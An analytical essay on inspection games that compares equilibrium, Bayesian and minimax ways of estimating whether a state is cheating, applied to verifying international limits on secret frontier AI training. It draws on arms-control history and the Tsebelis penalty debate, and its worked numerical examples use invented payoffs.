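# The probability of cheating in inspection games: equilibrium results, subjective priors and worst-case rules for secret AI training

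## Inspection games and the need for a probability of cheating

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which one party, the inspectee, has accepted a rule and may gain by breaking it, while another, the inspector, checks for violations and decides how to respond to what it finds. Game theorists have built such models since the early 1960s, first for nuclear test bans and later for nuclear safeguards, tax audits, pollution control and ticket checks on trains. The same problem now arises for artificial intelligence. Suppose several states agree to limit the training of frontier AI models, meaning the most capable ones, and an inspector comes to suspect one of these states of training such a model in secret. The inspector can demand access to a data centre, act on an ambiguous signal, or wait for a better one. To choose between these options, the inspector seems to need the probability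 that the state is cheating.

Proposals for such agreements are now concrete enough to show where a probability of cheating would be needed. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through an agreement between the United States and China under which each side must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. A joint secretariat compares records of chip use with chip inventories and asks for access when the evidence points to a breach. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by a group of Chinese, American and other authors, examines how the two countries could turn AI commitments into claims that an outsider can check. The threat model in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes states that spend billions of dollars on a forbidden project and potentially billions more on defeating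 the checks. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), national leaders might have to weigh the risk that a covert project succeeds despite the treaty against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. It is hard to see how they could do this without some idea of how likely the covert project is.

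Arms control negotiators faced a version of this problem in early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty that the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

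The gap between three and seven inspections could reflect a disagreement about how likely the Soviet Union was to cheat. But a government can also choose enough inspections to make cheating not worth the risk, based on what the other side stands to gain and lose, without estimating a probability of cheating. So it isn't obvious whether the inspector needs such a probability, or what kind of probability it would be.

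### Bayes' rule and the prior it needs

The ordinary way to reason from evidence to a probability is Bayes' rule. The prior is the probability of violation that the inspector holds before a piece of evidence comes in, and the posterior is the probability it holds afterwards. In the form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem*, the posterior equals the prior, times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. The arithmetic is easier in odds, the form used in *Bayes' rule*, an article on the website LessWrong:

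posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under violation than under compliance.

Suppose an inspector gives a state a 10 percent chance of training a forbidden model, and then learns that one of its data centres draws far more power than its declared work explains. Suppose 60 percent of violators would show such a draw, and 10 percent of compliers would too, for innocent reasons. The likelihood ratio is 6, so prior odds of 1 to 9 become posterior odds of 6 to 9, a probability of 40 percent. A second inspector who accepts the same likelihood ratio but starts at 1 percent would go from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 6 to 99, a little under 6 percent. Only because their priors differ, the first inspector might well demand access the next morning, while the second might write a letter asking for an explanation.

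For some inspection problems, failure data can supply a defensible prior. An engineer deciding how often to check a pump can look up how often pumps of that make fail. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002) observe in *Imperfect inspection games over time* that models in reliability theory usually take the distribution of failures as known, which leaves an optimisation problem for the inspector alone. A state, unlike a pump, can read or guess the inspection timetable and choose its actions accordingly. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) use this difference to separate inspection games, which involve a strategic adversary, from quality control and accident prevention, which do not.

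### A running example

Some illustrative payoffs, in arbitrary units, make the difficulty exact. Nobody has measured these values for any real state. A state that complies gets 0. A state that violates gains g = 3 if the violation stays hidden and loses b = 7 if the inspector detects it. The inspector loses c = 1 for an inspection, L = 50 for an undetected violation and l = 10 for a detected one. If there is a violation, an inspection finds it with probability s = 0.75, the detection probability. Without an inspection, every violation stays hidden.

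| | State complies | State violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector does not inspect | Inspector 0, state 0 | Inspector −50, state +3 |
| Inspector inspects | Inspector −1, state 0 | Inspector −21, state −4.5 |

The payoffs in the bottom right cell are averages. A state that violates under inspection has a 0.75 chance of losing 7 and a 0.25 chance of gaining 3, so its expected payoff is −5.25 + 0.75 = −4.5. The inspector loses 1 from carrying out the inspection and an expected 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 50 = 20 from damage, for a total of 21.

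In the table, even a detected violation hurts the inspector. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) makes the same assumption in a model of arms-control verification, because the inspector's highest priority is to deter violations, and catching them matters much less. The table leaves out false alarms, which are indications of violation from a state that is complying. Avenhaus adds them in a further version of the model, where they hurt both sides. They will matter once the inspector has to interpret an alarm.

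Let q be the probability that the state violates. The inspector's expected loss is 50q if it skips the inspection and 1 + 20q if it inspects. If q is 10 percent, skipping gives an expected loss of 5 and inspecting gives 3, so the inspector should inspect. If q is 2 percent, the losses are 1 and 1.4, so it should not. The decision therefore needs a probability, because an inspector who cannot tell whether q is closer to 2 percent or 10 percent cannot tell which option has the lower expected loss.

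But the state has the same table. If it expects no inspection, it does better to violate, since 3 beats 0. An inspector who expects a violation does better to inspect, since losing 21 is better than losing 50. If the state expects an inspection, it does better to comply, since 0 beats −4.5. An inspector who expects compliance does better not to inspect, which saves the cost of 1, and the state then does better to violate again. So for any fixed pair of choices, one of the two parties would do better to change its own.

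Game theorists deal with such circles by letting the players use mixed strategies, which assign probabilities to several actions. Here the inspector inspects with probability p and the state violates with probability q. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. Because of the circle, the game has no equilibrium in fixed choices, only one in mixed strategies, where q takes the value that makes the inspector indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. So q depends on the inspector's costs, even though it is the probability that the state violates.

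The circle depends on the inspection cost of 1, the smallest number in the table. Avenhaus's basic arms-control model leaves out inspection costs, and in that model the state complies as long as the chance that an inspection misses a violation is below b/(b + g), in the notation used here. With b = 7 and g = 3 that limit is 0.7, and inspections in the example miss a violation with probability 0.25, so free inspections of this quality would deter the state from cheating. Once inspections cost something, the inspector has a reason to skip some of them, and the state can hope to cheat without being inspected.

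Arms-control officials have long objected to this approach, complaining that analysts always assume a state might break an agreement it has ratified. Avenhaus answers that nobody can show compliance is an equilibrium without working out what the state would get by violating the agreement. This seems right, and it requires assuming only that a state could violate, not that it probably will.

### Where inspection games came from

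The early work grew out of the test-ban problem. In the early 1960s the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of inspection, and in 1962 Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation wrote *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, which Avenhaus and Krieger think probably contains the first genuine inspection game in the open literature. An inspector who can examine only some items from an assembly line, or only some of the seismic events in a year, would normally draw a random sample and apply textbook statistics. Dresher (1962) started from a weakness in this method, which is that a state with something to hide may tamper with the population from which the inspector draws.

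Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, retell Dresher's sequential game with a customs inspector and a smuggler. The game has n stages, and the inspector can inspect at only k of them, where k < n. The smuggler may act at most once and learns of each inspection as it happens, so always knows how many remain.

The smallest interesting case has two stages and one inspection, so one stage is always left open. Let the violator gain 1 by getting away with it, lose 1 if caught, and get 0 by never acting; an inspection at the right moment always succeeds. The formulas in von Stengel (2016), *Recursive Inspection Games*, give the solution, in which the inspector inspects at the first stage with probability 1/3 and the violator acts there with probability 1/3. A violator who acts at the first stage has a 2/3 chance of gaining 1 and a 1/3 chance of losing 1, for an average gain of 1/3.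 A violator who waits has a 1/3 chance of finding the inspection already used and gaining 1 safely, and otherwise does nothing, which also averages 1/3. Because acting and waiting have the same average gain, the violator cannot exploit the inspector's plan. The calculation produces a probability of cheating without needing one as an input.

In that game, whatever one side wins the other loses. Most real agreements don't work this way, and neither does the running example, in which the state loses 7 and the inspector loses 10 when a violation is detected. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) dropped the assumption and let the inspector announce a mixed strategy in advance. The inspectee has already promised to comply, so it can hardly threaten openly to break that promise. Later writers call this arrangement inspector leadership, or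 commitment. The inspector is bound to the announced strategy, and the inspectee then chooses.

*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) divides the work up to 1996 into three phases. Until about 1968, researchers studied problems raised by the test ban and focused more on strategy than on measurement error. The second phase began with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which inspectors compare a plant's records with its physical stock of nuclear material. Because measurements are never exact, a small shortfall may be due to theft or measurement error, so the models had to include statistical decision theory. The third phase, after 1985, dealt with problems raised by treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons, and by apparent failures of the non-proliferation system in Iraq and North Korea.

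*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a chapter in a handbook of game theory, is the broadest survey of the field's methods from that period. It covers auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance as well as arms control. Its general framework starts from a statistical test, in which the inspector uses data to decide whether the inspectee has complied, and turns the test into a game by letting an inspectee with something to conceal manipulate the data. The chapter solves two models of this kind, one for material accountancy and one for checking reported data. It then covers sequential games like Dresher's, where the inspector must ration a few inspections over time, and ends with leadership.

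Economists have begun to apply this approach to AI. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in frontier development between a leading and a following country, either of which may advance in secret, and calculates how much monitoring would make a secret advance unattractive. In Gan's illustrative example, a 32 percent chance of catching the advance in time is enough. That figure follows from the assumed payoffs and requires no estimate of how likely either country is to cheat. It also offers little reassurance to a government that already suspects its rival, because at that level of monitoring an attempted secret advance would succeed about 68 percent of the time.

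### Equilibrium, subjective prior, worst case

A government in that position can choose among three broad treatments, which differ in whether they use a probability of violation and, if they do, where it comes from.

The equilibrium treatment makes the probability of cheating endogenous. Both sides' payoffs determine it, so it changes when the inspector's costs or commitments change. This treatment assumes a strategic state, one that violates only when it gains from doing so, and is of little use for analyzing a government that would build the AI model whatever the inspectors did.

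A Bayesian inspector instead starts with a subjective prior, a degree of belief based on intelligence, past conduct and what it knows about the people in charge, and updates it as evidence arrives. The prior can allow for committed violators, who always violate, and unconditional compliers, who never do. Someone then has to justify the prior, and the power draw example showed how much can depend on that justification.

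The worst-case approach needs no prior. Under the minimax rule, the inspector works out the worst possible expected loss for each action and chooses the action for which that loss is smallest. The rule suits deep uncertainty, where informed people cannot agree on a single probability or defend one. Secret AI programmes are a plausible case, since public estimates about them are few and rough. The drawback is that the inspector may spend a great deal guarding against something that is almost certainly not happening.

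These treatments lead to different decisions in the running example. A Bayesian inspector with a firm 1 percent prior on cheating does not inspect, since the expected loss is 0.5 from skipping and 1.2 from inspecting. A minimax inspector always inspects, since the worst-case loss is 21 from inspecting and 50 from skipping. In equilibrium the inspector randomizes, so the state cannot predict whether it will be inspected.

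## How equilibrium fixes the violation probability

The payoffs in the table determine how often the inspector inspects and how often the state violates in equilibrium. Game theorists call a fixed choice, such as always inspecting, a pure strategy. The example has no equilibrium in which both sides use pure strategies, because of the circle of best replies. It also has no equilibrium in which only one side randomizes, because the other side's fixed choice would give the randomizing side a clear best reply. Both sides must therefore randomize in equilibrium.

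### The two indifference conditions

A side that randomizes must expect the same payoff from both of its options, or it would always pick the better one. This requirement determines both probabilities.

If the inspector inspects with probability p, a violation has a probability ps of detection, since the inspector must both inspect and find what is there. A state that violates loses b with probability ps and gains g with probability 1 − ps, so its expected payoff is

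g(1 − ps) − b × ps = g − ps(g + b)

Complying pays 0. Setting the two equal gives the inspection probability at which the state is indifferent:

p* = g / (s(g + b)) = 3 / (0.75 × 10) = 0.40

When the inspector inspects 40 percent of the time, a violation has a 30 percent chance of detection, so its expected payoff is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0.

The inspector has to weigh the cost of an inspection, c, against what the inspection saves. With probability qs there is a violation and the inspection finds it, in which case the inspector loses l instead of L. The expected saving is therefore qs(L − l), and the inspector is indifferent when this equals c:

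q* = c / (s(L − l)) = 1 / (0.75 × 40) = 1/30

So the state violates with a probability of about 3.3 percent, and the inspector expects to lose about 1.67 whether it inspects or not.

Only q = 1/30 is consistent with both sides' incentives. If q were higher, the inspector would always inspect, so the state would never violate and q would be 0. If q were lower, the inspector would never inspect, so the state would always violate and q would be 1. The same reasoning rules out every value of p except 0.40.

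The formula for q* contains the inspector's cost, the inspector's two losses and the detection probability, but not g or b. What the state stands to gain or lose has no effect on how often it violates, because each side's probability comes from the other side's indifference condition.

Suppose a secret model turns out to be worth twice as much to the state as everyone had thought, 6 instead of 3. If both sides know about the change and play the new equilibrium, the inspector inspects 62 percent of the time instead of 40, and the state still violates with probability 1/30, although an intelligence analyst who learned of the higher value would naturally raise the probability that the state is cheating.

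### What moves each probability

Changing one payoff at a time shows the pattern.

| Change to the example | Inspection probability p* | Violation probability q* | Inspector's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 3.3% | 1.67 |
| Penalty b doubled to 14 | 24% | 3.3% | 1.67 |
| State's gain g doubled to 6 | 62% | 3.3% | 1.67 |
| Inspection cost c halved to 0.5 | 40% | 1.7% | 0.83 |
| Loss L from a hidden violation doubled to 100 | 40% | 1.5% | 1.48 |
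| Detection probability s raised to 0.9 | 33% | 2.8% | 1.39 |

Doubling the penalty lets the inspector inspect less often but does not change its expected loss. The chance of an undetected violation rises from 2.3 to 2.7 percent, and the extra damage exactly cancels the benefit of inspecting less. Halving the inspection cost helps the inspector because inspections become worthwhile at a lower level of suspicion, so the state must violate half as often to keep the inspector indifferent. Better detection lowers the probabilities of both inspection and violation, since s appears in both formulas.

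The row for L is the hardest to believe. The more damage a hidden violation does, the less often the state commits one. If L were 5,000, q* would be about 1 in 3,700, and the inspector's expected loss would be only about 1.34. For this to happen, the state must know how much the inspector fears the violation and count on the inspector acting on that fear. That is a strong assumption for rival governments, which may be unsure of each other's payoffs.

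The pattern does not depend on the particular cost in the example. In Avenhaus's version with false alarms, inspections are free, but the inspector has a reason to skip some because false alarms hurt it. The violation probability depends on the inspector's losses and the inspection's two error rates, and again not on the state's payoffs.

With several sites, the result becomes slightly weaker. In *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds*, Deutsch, Golany and colleagues (2013) studied an inspector who divides a limited resource among sites while a violator chooses where to cheat. Suppose the violator might cheat at either of two data centres, and a unit of inspection effort at the site where it cheats saves the inspector 40 if that is the first site and 20 if it is the second. If the resource is too small to deter the violator, it cheats at the first site with probability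 1/3 and at the second with probability 2/3 in equilibrium. These probabilities depend only on the inspector's payoffs, but the violator's own payoffs help to determine which sites it considers. A larger inspection budget can therefore leave the inspector worse off, because once the most tempting sites are covered well enough, the violator begins to use another site too, where the inspector has little or nothing in place.

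### When the state violates for certain

Both formulas assume that inspections can deter the state and are worth their cost. If the formula for p* or q* gives a value above 1, the mixed equilibrium does not exist.

If s is below g/(g + b), which is 0.3 in the example, a state violates even when it is certain to be inspected. Avenhaus found the same limit for free inspections, but expressed it as a chance of a miss instead of a chance of detection. With s = 0.25, a state that violates under certain inspection expects 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 7 = 0.5, which is more than the 0 it gets from complying, so it always violates. The inspector still inspects every time, because an inspection costs 1 and reduces the expected damage by 0.25 × 40 = 10.

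If c is above s(L − l), which is 30 in the example, inspecting isn't worthwhile even when the state is certain to violate. At a cost of 31, the inspector would lose 51 by inspecting a known violator and 50 by not inspecting. So the inspector never inspects, and the state, anticipating this, always violates.

As c rises towards 30, the violation probability q* climbs smoothly towards 100 percent. As the detection probability s falls towards 0.3, q* rises only to about 8 percent, but just below 0.3 it jumps to 100 percent. If one expert thinks inspectors would find a secret training run 31 percent of the time and another thinks 29 percent, the model implies a violation probability of about 8 percent under the first estimate and 100 percent under the second. Near this limit, a government with only a rough estimate of its own detection probability cannot use the model to tell whether cheating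 is rare or certain.

### Tsebelis and the weather

The claim that penalties don't affect violations caused a long argument in political science, which began with *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis 1989). Tsebelis contrasted a driver deciding whether to speed with a person deciding whether to go out without an umbrella. The person needs only the probability of rain, because the decision doesn't affect the rain. The driver's problem is different because the police choose where to patrol partly by how much they expect people to speed. Analysts who treat the two problems alike commit what Tsebelis called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, as if the driver were alone on an island with nature as the only opponent. He found examples in writing on regulation, economic sanctions and organizations.

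Economists who study crime commonly took the probability of punishment as given and asked how a potential criminal would respond. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021) quotes Tsebelis's charge that they were "mistaking the equilibrium mixed strategy of the opponent for a probability distribution." The paper responds with a model in which police officers and thieves both randomize over locations, so the model determines the chances of arrest and conviction.

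Tsebelis also drew the conclusion about penalties, and made it the title of another article, *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990). Chiarini and Marzano (2016), in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, retell the reasoning as a sequence of adjustments, which we can illustrate with the running example. Suppose the penalty doubles to 14 while the inspector still inspects 40 percent of the time. A violation now has an expected payoff of 3 − 0.3 × 17 = −2.1, so the state stops violating. The inspector notices that its inspections find nothing and cuts them back. Once it inspects less than 24 percent of the time, a violation again has a positive expected payoff, so the higher penalty deters violations only until the inspector responds. This reasoning doesn't prove that the two sides settle at the new equilibrium, since each could overshoot, and experiments are needed to test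 whether people behave this way.

Two claims should be judged separately. The first is that an opponent's probability of acting is not a fixed quantity like the chance of rain. The second is that changing a player's payoffs leaves that player's own behaviour unchanged. Critics have weakened the second claim much more than the first.

In *Crime and Punishment*, a printed exchange, Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990) argued over how well a one-shot, two-player game can represent law enforcement. Bianco wanted a repeated game, and this objection is partly right. Playing the one-shot equilibrium in every round is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, so repetition alone does not refute Tsebelis. But repetition can add other equilibria, including some in which the inspector keeps inspecting because the state would start violating if it stopped. The one-shot game then no longer determines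 how often the state violates.

Ordeshook objected that two players are too few and accused Tsebelis of technical errors. Tsebelis defended the original analysis against both critics. The number of players turned out to matter. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in a note also titled *Crime and Punishment*, worked out general conditions that determine whether a player's payoffs affect that player's own equilibrium behaviour. They found that Tsebelis's result holds in some cases and fails in others, depending on how a player is linked to the others in the game. They thought Tsebelis's broader criticism of decision theory had survived the commentary.

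A small extension of the running example has a link of this kind. Suppose two allied governments can each inspect, independently and at a cost of 1, and each suffers the full loss from a violation. An inspection is wasted if the ally would have found the violation anyway. If both governments follow the same strategy, each inspects about 22 percent of the time and the state violates with a probability of about 4.0 percent. If the penalty doubles, both governments inspect less, so they duplicate each other's work less often and each inspection is worth more. The violation probability then falls slightly, to about 3.7 percent, so the penalty does have a small deterrent effect in this version.

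Chiarini and Marzano object to Tsebelis's assumption that the two sides' payoffs are independent, which they say is rarely true. In the tax evasion game they use, the revenue agency keeps the fine. Suppose the tax is 100, an audit costs 20, and a caught evader pays the tax plus an equal fine. The taxpayer then evades with probability 10 percent and the agency audits with probability 50 percent. If the fine rises to three times the tax, these probabilities fall to 5 and 25 percent. The higher fine deters evasion because it makes audits more profitable for the agency.

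Similarly, in Avenhaus's model of ticket checks on trains, the share of passengers who travel without paying equals the cost of checking one passenger divided by the fine, so a higher fine means less evasion. The fare does not affect this share because the inspector does not collect it from evaders, which is consistent with Tsebelis's result. The model also implies that fines exactly cover the cost of the inspectors. When Munich's city treasurer complained in 1997 that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, Avenhaus suggested that regular fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors in time.

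The linkage objection is sound for taxes and tickets, where the penalty is income for the inspector. For states, I think the penalty will often be a loss to the inspector instead, because the usual penalties are sanctions, which also hurt the countries that impose them.

Suppose that doubling the penalty to 14 requires sanctions that also hurt the inspector, raising its loss from a detected violation from 10 to 20. Detection is then worth less to the inspector, so the harsher penalty raises the equilibrium probability of a violation, q*, from 3.3 to 4.4 percent.

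Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992) made the most general reply in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* They named the claim about payoffs the Payoff Irrelevance Proposition and showed that, when both sides move at once, it holds only for discrete choices and sufficiently small changes in payoffs. They also showed that it fails when the policy-maker moves first, as when an inspector announces a strategy and is bound to it. Andreozzi (2004), in *Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game*, found that giving such an inspector stronger incentives to enforce the law increases violations.

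Both restrictions matter in the running example. Cutting the penalty from 7 to below 1 pushes g/(g + b) above the detection probability of 0.75, so the state violates for certain instead of with probability 1/30. To see the effect of discrete choices, suppose instead that the inspector can choose any level of effort x between 0 and 1, which finds a violation with probability 0.75x and costs 1.25x², so that each further step costs more than the last. The state is still indifferent when x is 0.40. The inspector will choose that level only if its marginal cost, 2.5 × 0.40 = 1, equals the marginal saving, 30q, so q is again 1/30. But if the penalty doubles, the effort that keeps the state indifferent falls to 0.235 and its marginal cost to 0.59, which lowers q to just under 2 percent. Real inspectors can usually vary their effort, so this objection seems the most damaging to the idea that penalties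 have no effect.

In the versions of the game with two governments, fines or variable effort, the violation probability still depends on what inspections cost the inspector, so an analyst can't estimate it from the state's motives alone.

### What a mixed strategy means for a single state

For train passengers, a violation probability of 1/30 can mean that one in thirty travels without a ticket. Its meaning is less clear for a single government that either is or isn't training a forbidden model. A game theory lecture listed on CosmoLearning gives three interpretations of a mixed strategy: people literally randomize, the probabilities are another player's belief about what they will do, or the probabilities are the proportions of a population that choose each action. The textbook chapter *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* introduces the idea through what it calls stochastic steady states, which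 suits situations that recur many times.

Interpreting the violation probability as the share of a population that cheats is little help with a single state. Only a few governments could train a frontier model, they differ in almost every relevant way, and each may face the decision only once or twice. The remaining interpretations are that the state deliberately randomizes or that the probability describes a belief about what the state will do.

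It makes sense for the inspector to draw lots to decide which data centre to visit each month, because a state that could predict the visits would cheat between them. It is much harder to imagine a cabinet drawing lots to decide whether to start a secret project costing billions of dollars, though a state might randomize smaller choices, such as the starting month or the site.

A further difficulty, which Chiarini and Marzano stress, is that neither side in a mixed equilibrium has a positive reason to use its equilibrium probabilities. If the inspector inspects 40 percent of the time, the state expects a payoff of 0 whether it violates, complies or mixes the two, so it would do just as well to violate every time. The state's violation probability of 1/30 keeps the inspector indifferent, but the state has no motive to keep the inspector indifferent.

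The economist John Harsanyi proposed a solution in 1973, which Chiarini and Marzano adopt. Players usually know some small thing about their own payoffs that the other side does not. Suppose the state's gain from a hidden violation is somewhere between 2.7 and 3.3, with every value equally likely, and only the state knows which. If the inspector inspects about 42.5 percent of the time, the state strictly prefers to violate when its gain is above 3.28 and to comply when it is below. The state never randomizes, but the inspector cannot see the gain and so still faces a violation probability of 1/30, because values above 3.28 make up one thirtieth of the range. As the range shrinks towards 3, the inspection probability approaches the original 40 percent.

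This supports reading q* as the inspector's belief, which is the more plausible reading for a single state. Unlike most beliefs, however, it has to fit the behaviour it produces. If the inspector thought the chance of a violation was 10 percent, it would always inspect. A state that foresaw this would comply, and the belief would be wrong. In the example, 1/30 is the only belief consistent with both sides' incentives. A real inspector may not hold this belief, and a real state may not have worked out what the inspector believes.

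A state may also want its rivals to be unsure of its military strength. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) studies models in which two states invest in military capacity and then bargain in a crisis, going to war if the bargaining fails. Neither state starts with any private information, but across a large class of these models, each has an incentive to keep the other unsure how strongly it has armed, even though this creates a risk of war. The paper uses this result to explain why governments spend so much on military secrecy and so often disagree about the balance of power.

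Their result makes deliberate unpredictability more credible than it seems when one pictures a cabinet drawing lots. It also means that the other state may have deliberately created some of an inspector's uncertainty, and that better intelligence may prompt that state to work harder at concealment. But the models concern states that are free to arm, while the state in the running example has signed an agreement. Its expected payoff in equilibrium is 0, the same as if everyone knew that it complied, so it gains nothing from being unpredictable in the inspection game alone. Any motive would have to come from outside the agreement. For example, a government that keeps its promise on AI training might still want rivals to be unsure how capable its permitted military systems are, and could resist an inspection for that reason.

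## When the inspector commits in advance

So far the two sides have chosen simultaneously. Under inspector leadership, the state knows the inspection probability p before it chooses. It then picks whichever action has the higher expected payoff, so the inspector's choice of p determines the violation probability.

### A jump at 40 percent

In the running example, a state expects 3 − 7.5p if it violates and gets 0 if it complies. It therefore violates for certain if p is below 0.40 and complies for certain if p is above 0.40.

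| Announced p | State's expected payoff from violating | State's choice | Inspector's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3.00 | Violate | 50.00 |
| 0.20 | +1.50 | Violate | 44.20 |
| 0.39 | +0.08 | Violate | 38.69 |
| 0.41 | −0.08 | Comply | 0.41 |
| 0.60 | −1.50 | Comply | 0.60 |
| 1.00 | −4.50 | Comply | 1.00 |

Once the state complies, the inspector's only losses come from inspections, so its expected loss is p. Its best announcement is therefore just over 0.40, for a loss of about 0.40, compared with 1.67 when it cannot commit. It inspects almost exactly as often in both cases, but commitment eliminates the violations. Without commitment, the state violates one time in 30. The inspector's expected loss is 38.4 when the state violates and 0.40 when it complies, which averages to 1.67.

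At an inspection probability of exactly 0.40, the state is indifferent between complying and violating, so the theory has to specify which it does. According to von Stengel's history, Maschler assumed that an indifferent inspectee would choose the action the inspector prefers, and noted that a slightly higher inspection probability would otherwise achieve nearly the same result. Rudolf Avenhaus, Akira Okada and Shmuel Zamir later showed why this assumption isn't needed. If the state sometimes violated at 0.40, the inspector would do better to announce a slightly higher probability, but one still closer to 0.40 would always be better, so the inspector would have no best announcement. An equilibrium therefore requires the state to comply at 0.40. Von Stengel and Zamir then analyzed leadership games in general.

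Commitment also reverses which side's payoffs matter. Doubling the penalty made no difference to violations in the simultaneous game, but here it lowers the threshold from 0.40 to 0.24 and reduces the inspector's loss. The damage L from a hidden violation affected the violation probability in the simultaneous game but has no effect on the threshold. An inspector who can commit therefore needs intelligence about what the state would gain from cheating in order to choose p.

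Underestimating the state's gain does much more harm than overestimating it. If the gain is really 3.3 instead of 3, the threshold is about 0.43, and an inspector who announced 0.41 faces certain violation and a loss of about 38. Announcing 0.60 would deter a state with a gain of up to 5.7 and add only 0.19 to the inspector's loss. Inspecting every time would deter a state with a gain of up to 21, and the loss would be 1.00, still less than the 1.67 in the simultaneous game. An inspector who can commit but is unsure of the state's motives should therefore err toward inspecting too often, at least when the loss from an inspection is this small compared with the damage from a violation.

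### Quotas and announced tests

Real agreements often fix the number of inspections instead of a probability, as American and Soviet negotiators tried to do in 1963. Commitment helps less when the number is fixed. Suppose a two-stage game allows one inspection, and the inspector loses 1 from an undetected violation and 0.5 from a detected one. Von Stengel's formulas give an average loss of 0.67 without commitment. If the inspector commits to inspecting at the first stage with probability 1/3, and otherwise at the second, the loss falls to 0.33.

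The remaining loss comes from the quota. The state complies at the first stage, but one time in three the inspector uses its only inspection there, and the state then violates without risk of detection. Von Stengel proves that in longer games, too, the inspectee complies while any inspections remain and violates once they run out. He suggests that a treaty could instead set an overall frequency of inspections and use a public randomization device to decide when they happen. The state would then never know that no inspector could come.

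An inspector can also commit to how it will interpret evidence. In Avenhaus and Okada (1992), *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, the inspector announces a test procedure that specifies which observations will raise an alarm, and the inspectee then decides whether to comply. They write that various international safeguards systems use this principle. Their model includes false alarms.

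False alarms make deterrence harder because they lower the state's payoff from complying. Suppose the inspector tests every time, a false alarm lowers the state's payoff by 2, and 10 percent of tests on a complying state produce one. The expected payoff from complying is then −0.2 instead of 0. If the state's payoff is 3 from an undetected violation and −7 from a detected one, it complies only if the test misses at most 68 percent of violations, compared with 70 percent if there were no false alarms. Since false alarms also hurt the inspector, it chooses the test with the fewest false alarms that still deters violations. The state complies in the resulting equilibrium, so every alarm is false.

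### Why the inspector is tempted to stop

Suppose the inspector has announced 0.41 and the state believes it. The state complies, so each inspection costs 1 and finds nothing. The inspector could save money by skipping this month's visit, and next month's for the same reason. A state that expects the inspector to reason this way won't believe the announcement, and the two sides are back in the simultaneous game, with its loss of 1.67.

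Responding to an alarm raises a similar problem. Officials who think the state is deterred will expect any alarm to be false, and will hesitate to start a crisis over it. But the state complies only because it expects them to act. Let r be the probability that the inspector imposes the penalty after detecting a violation, and suppose the state otherwise keeps its gain of 3. Deterrence then requires p × 0.75 × r to be at least 0.30. If r is one half, the inspector must inspect at least 80 percent of the time. If r is below 0.40, even constant inspection won't deter the state.

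Achim and Knoepfle (2025), in *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships*, show how oversight changes over time when the inspector can't commit in advance. In their main example, a foreign aid donor continually decides whether to keep paying a recipient. The recipient's hidden effort determines whether it still meets the conditions for aid, and the donor can check only by paying for an inspection. After a clean inspection, the donor trusts the recipient and stops checking for a while. The recipient then makes no effort, trust declines, and eventually the donor starts inspecting at random again. If trust becomes very low, the relationship may recover or break down for good.

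A donor with the power to commit would do better. If the relationship was worth having, the donor would settle into inspecting at a fixed rate and always paying, and the recipient would always make the effort. Judging by this model, an AI agreement would need particular attention in the months after a clean inspection, since both sides then know that another visit is unlikely. Without commitment, technology that makes inspections cheaper can make things worse, because the donor may inspect so much that the relationship is no longer worth the recipient's effort.

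### Ways to make the promise hold

The most direct remedy is to take the decision to visit away from the inspector. If a treaty requires a public draw, everyone can see when the draw calls for a visit, so the inspector cannot quietly skip one. But the rule does little to control the quality of the visit. If the inspector announces a visit probability of 0.41 and its teams become careless, so that a visit finds a violation only 70 percent of the time instead of 75, the overall chance of detection drops below 30 percent and the state violates.

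Without a public draw, a promise to inspect at random is especially hard to enforce, because a month without a visit could follow from either an honest draw or a broken promise. In *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, Ahmadzadeh (2026) gives this as one reason regulators may be unable to commit. Another is political pressure to drop a policy once it no longer looks efficient.

Another remedy is to pay for the monitoring before the state chooses. If the inspector has already hired the staff and installed the sensors, it saves nothing by leaving them idle. But an inspection may also strain relations with an ally or reveal what the inspector's intelligence services already know, and paying in advance doesn't remove those reasons not to inspect.

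Achim and Knoepfle (2024), in *Relational enforcement*, point out that if the inspector is reimbursed instead, it will still be tempted to skip visits when the payment is less than their true cost, and will visit too often when the payment is more. They prefer to separate the body that schedules inspections from the body that carries them out. In German banking supervision, for example, the European Central Bank or the national regulator BaFin schedules audits, and the Bundesbank carries them out. The scheduler doesn't bear the cost, so it has no reason to cut back on inspections. Between rival states, this might mean an international secretariat that draws the schedule and national teams that must follow it.

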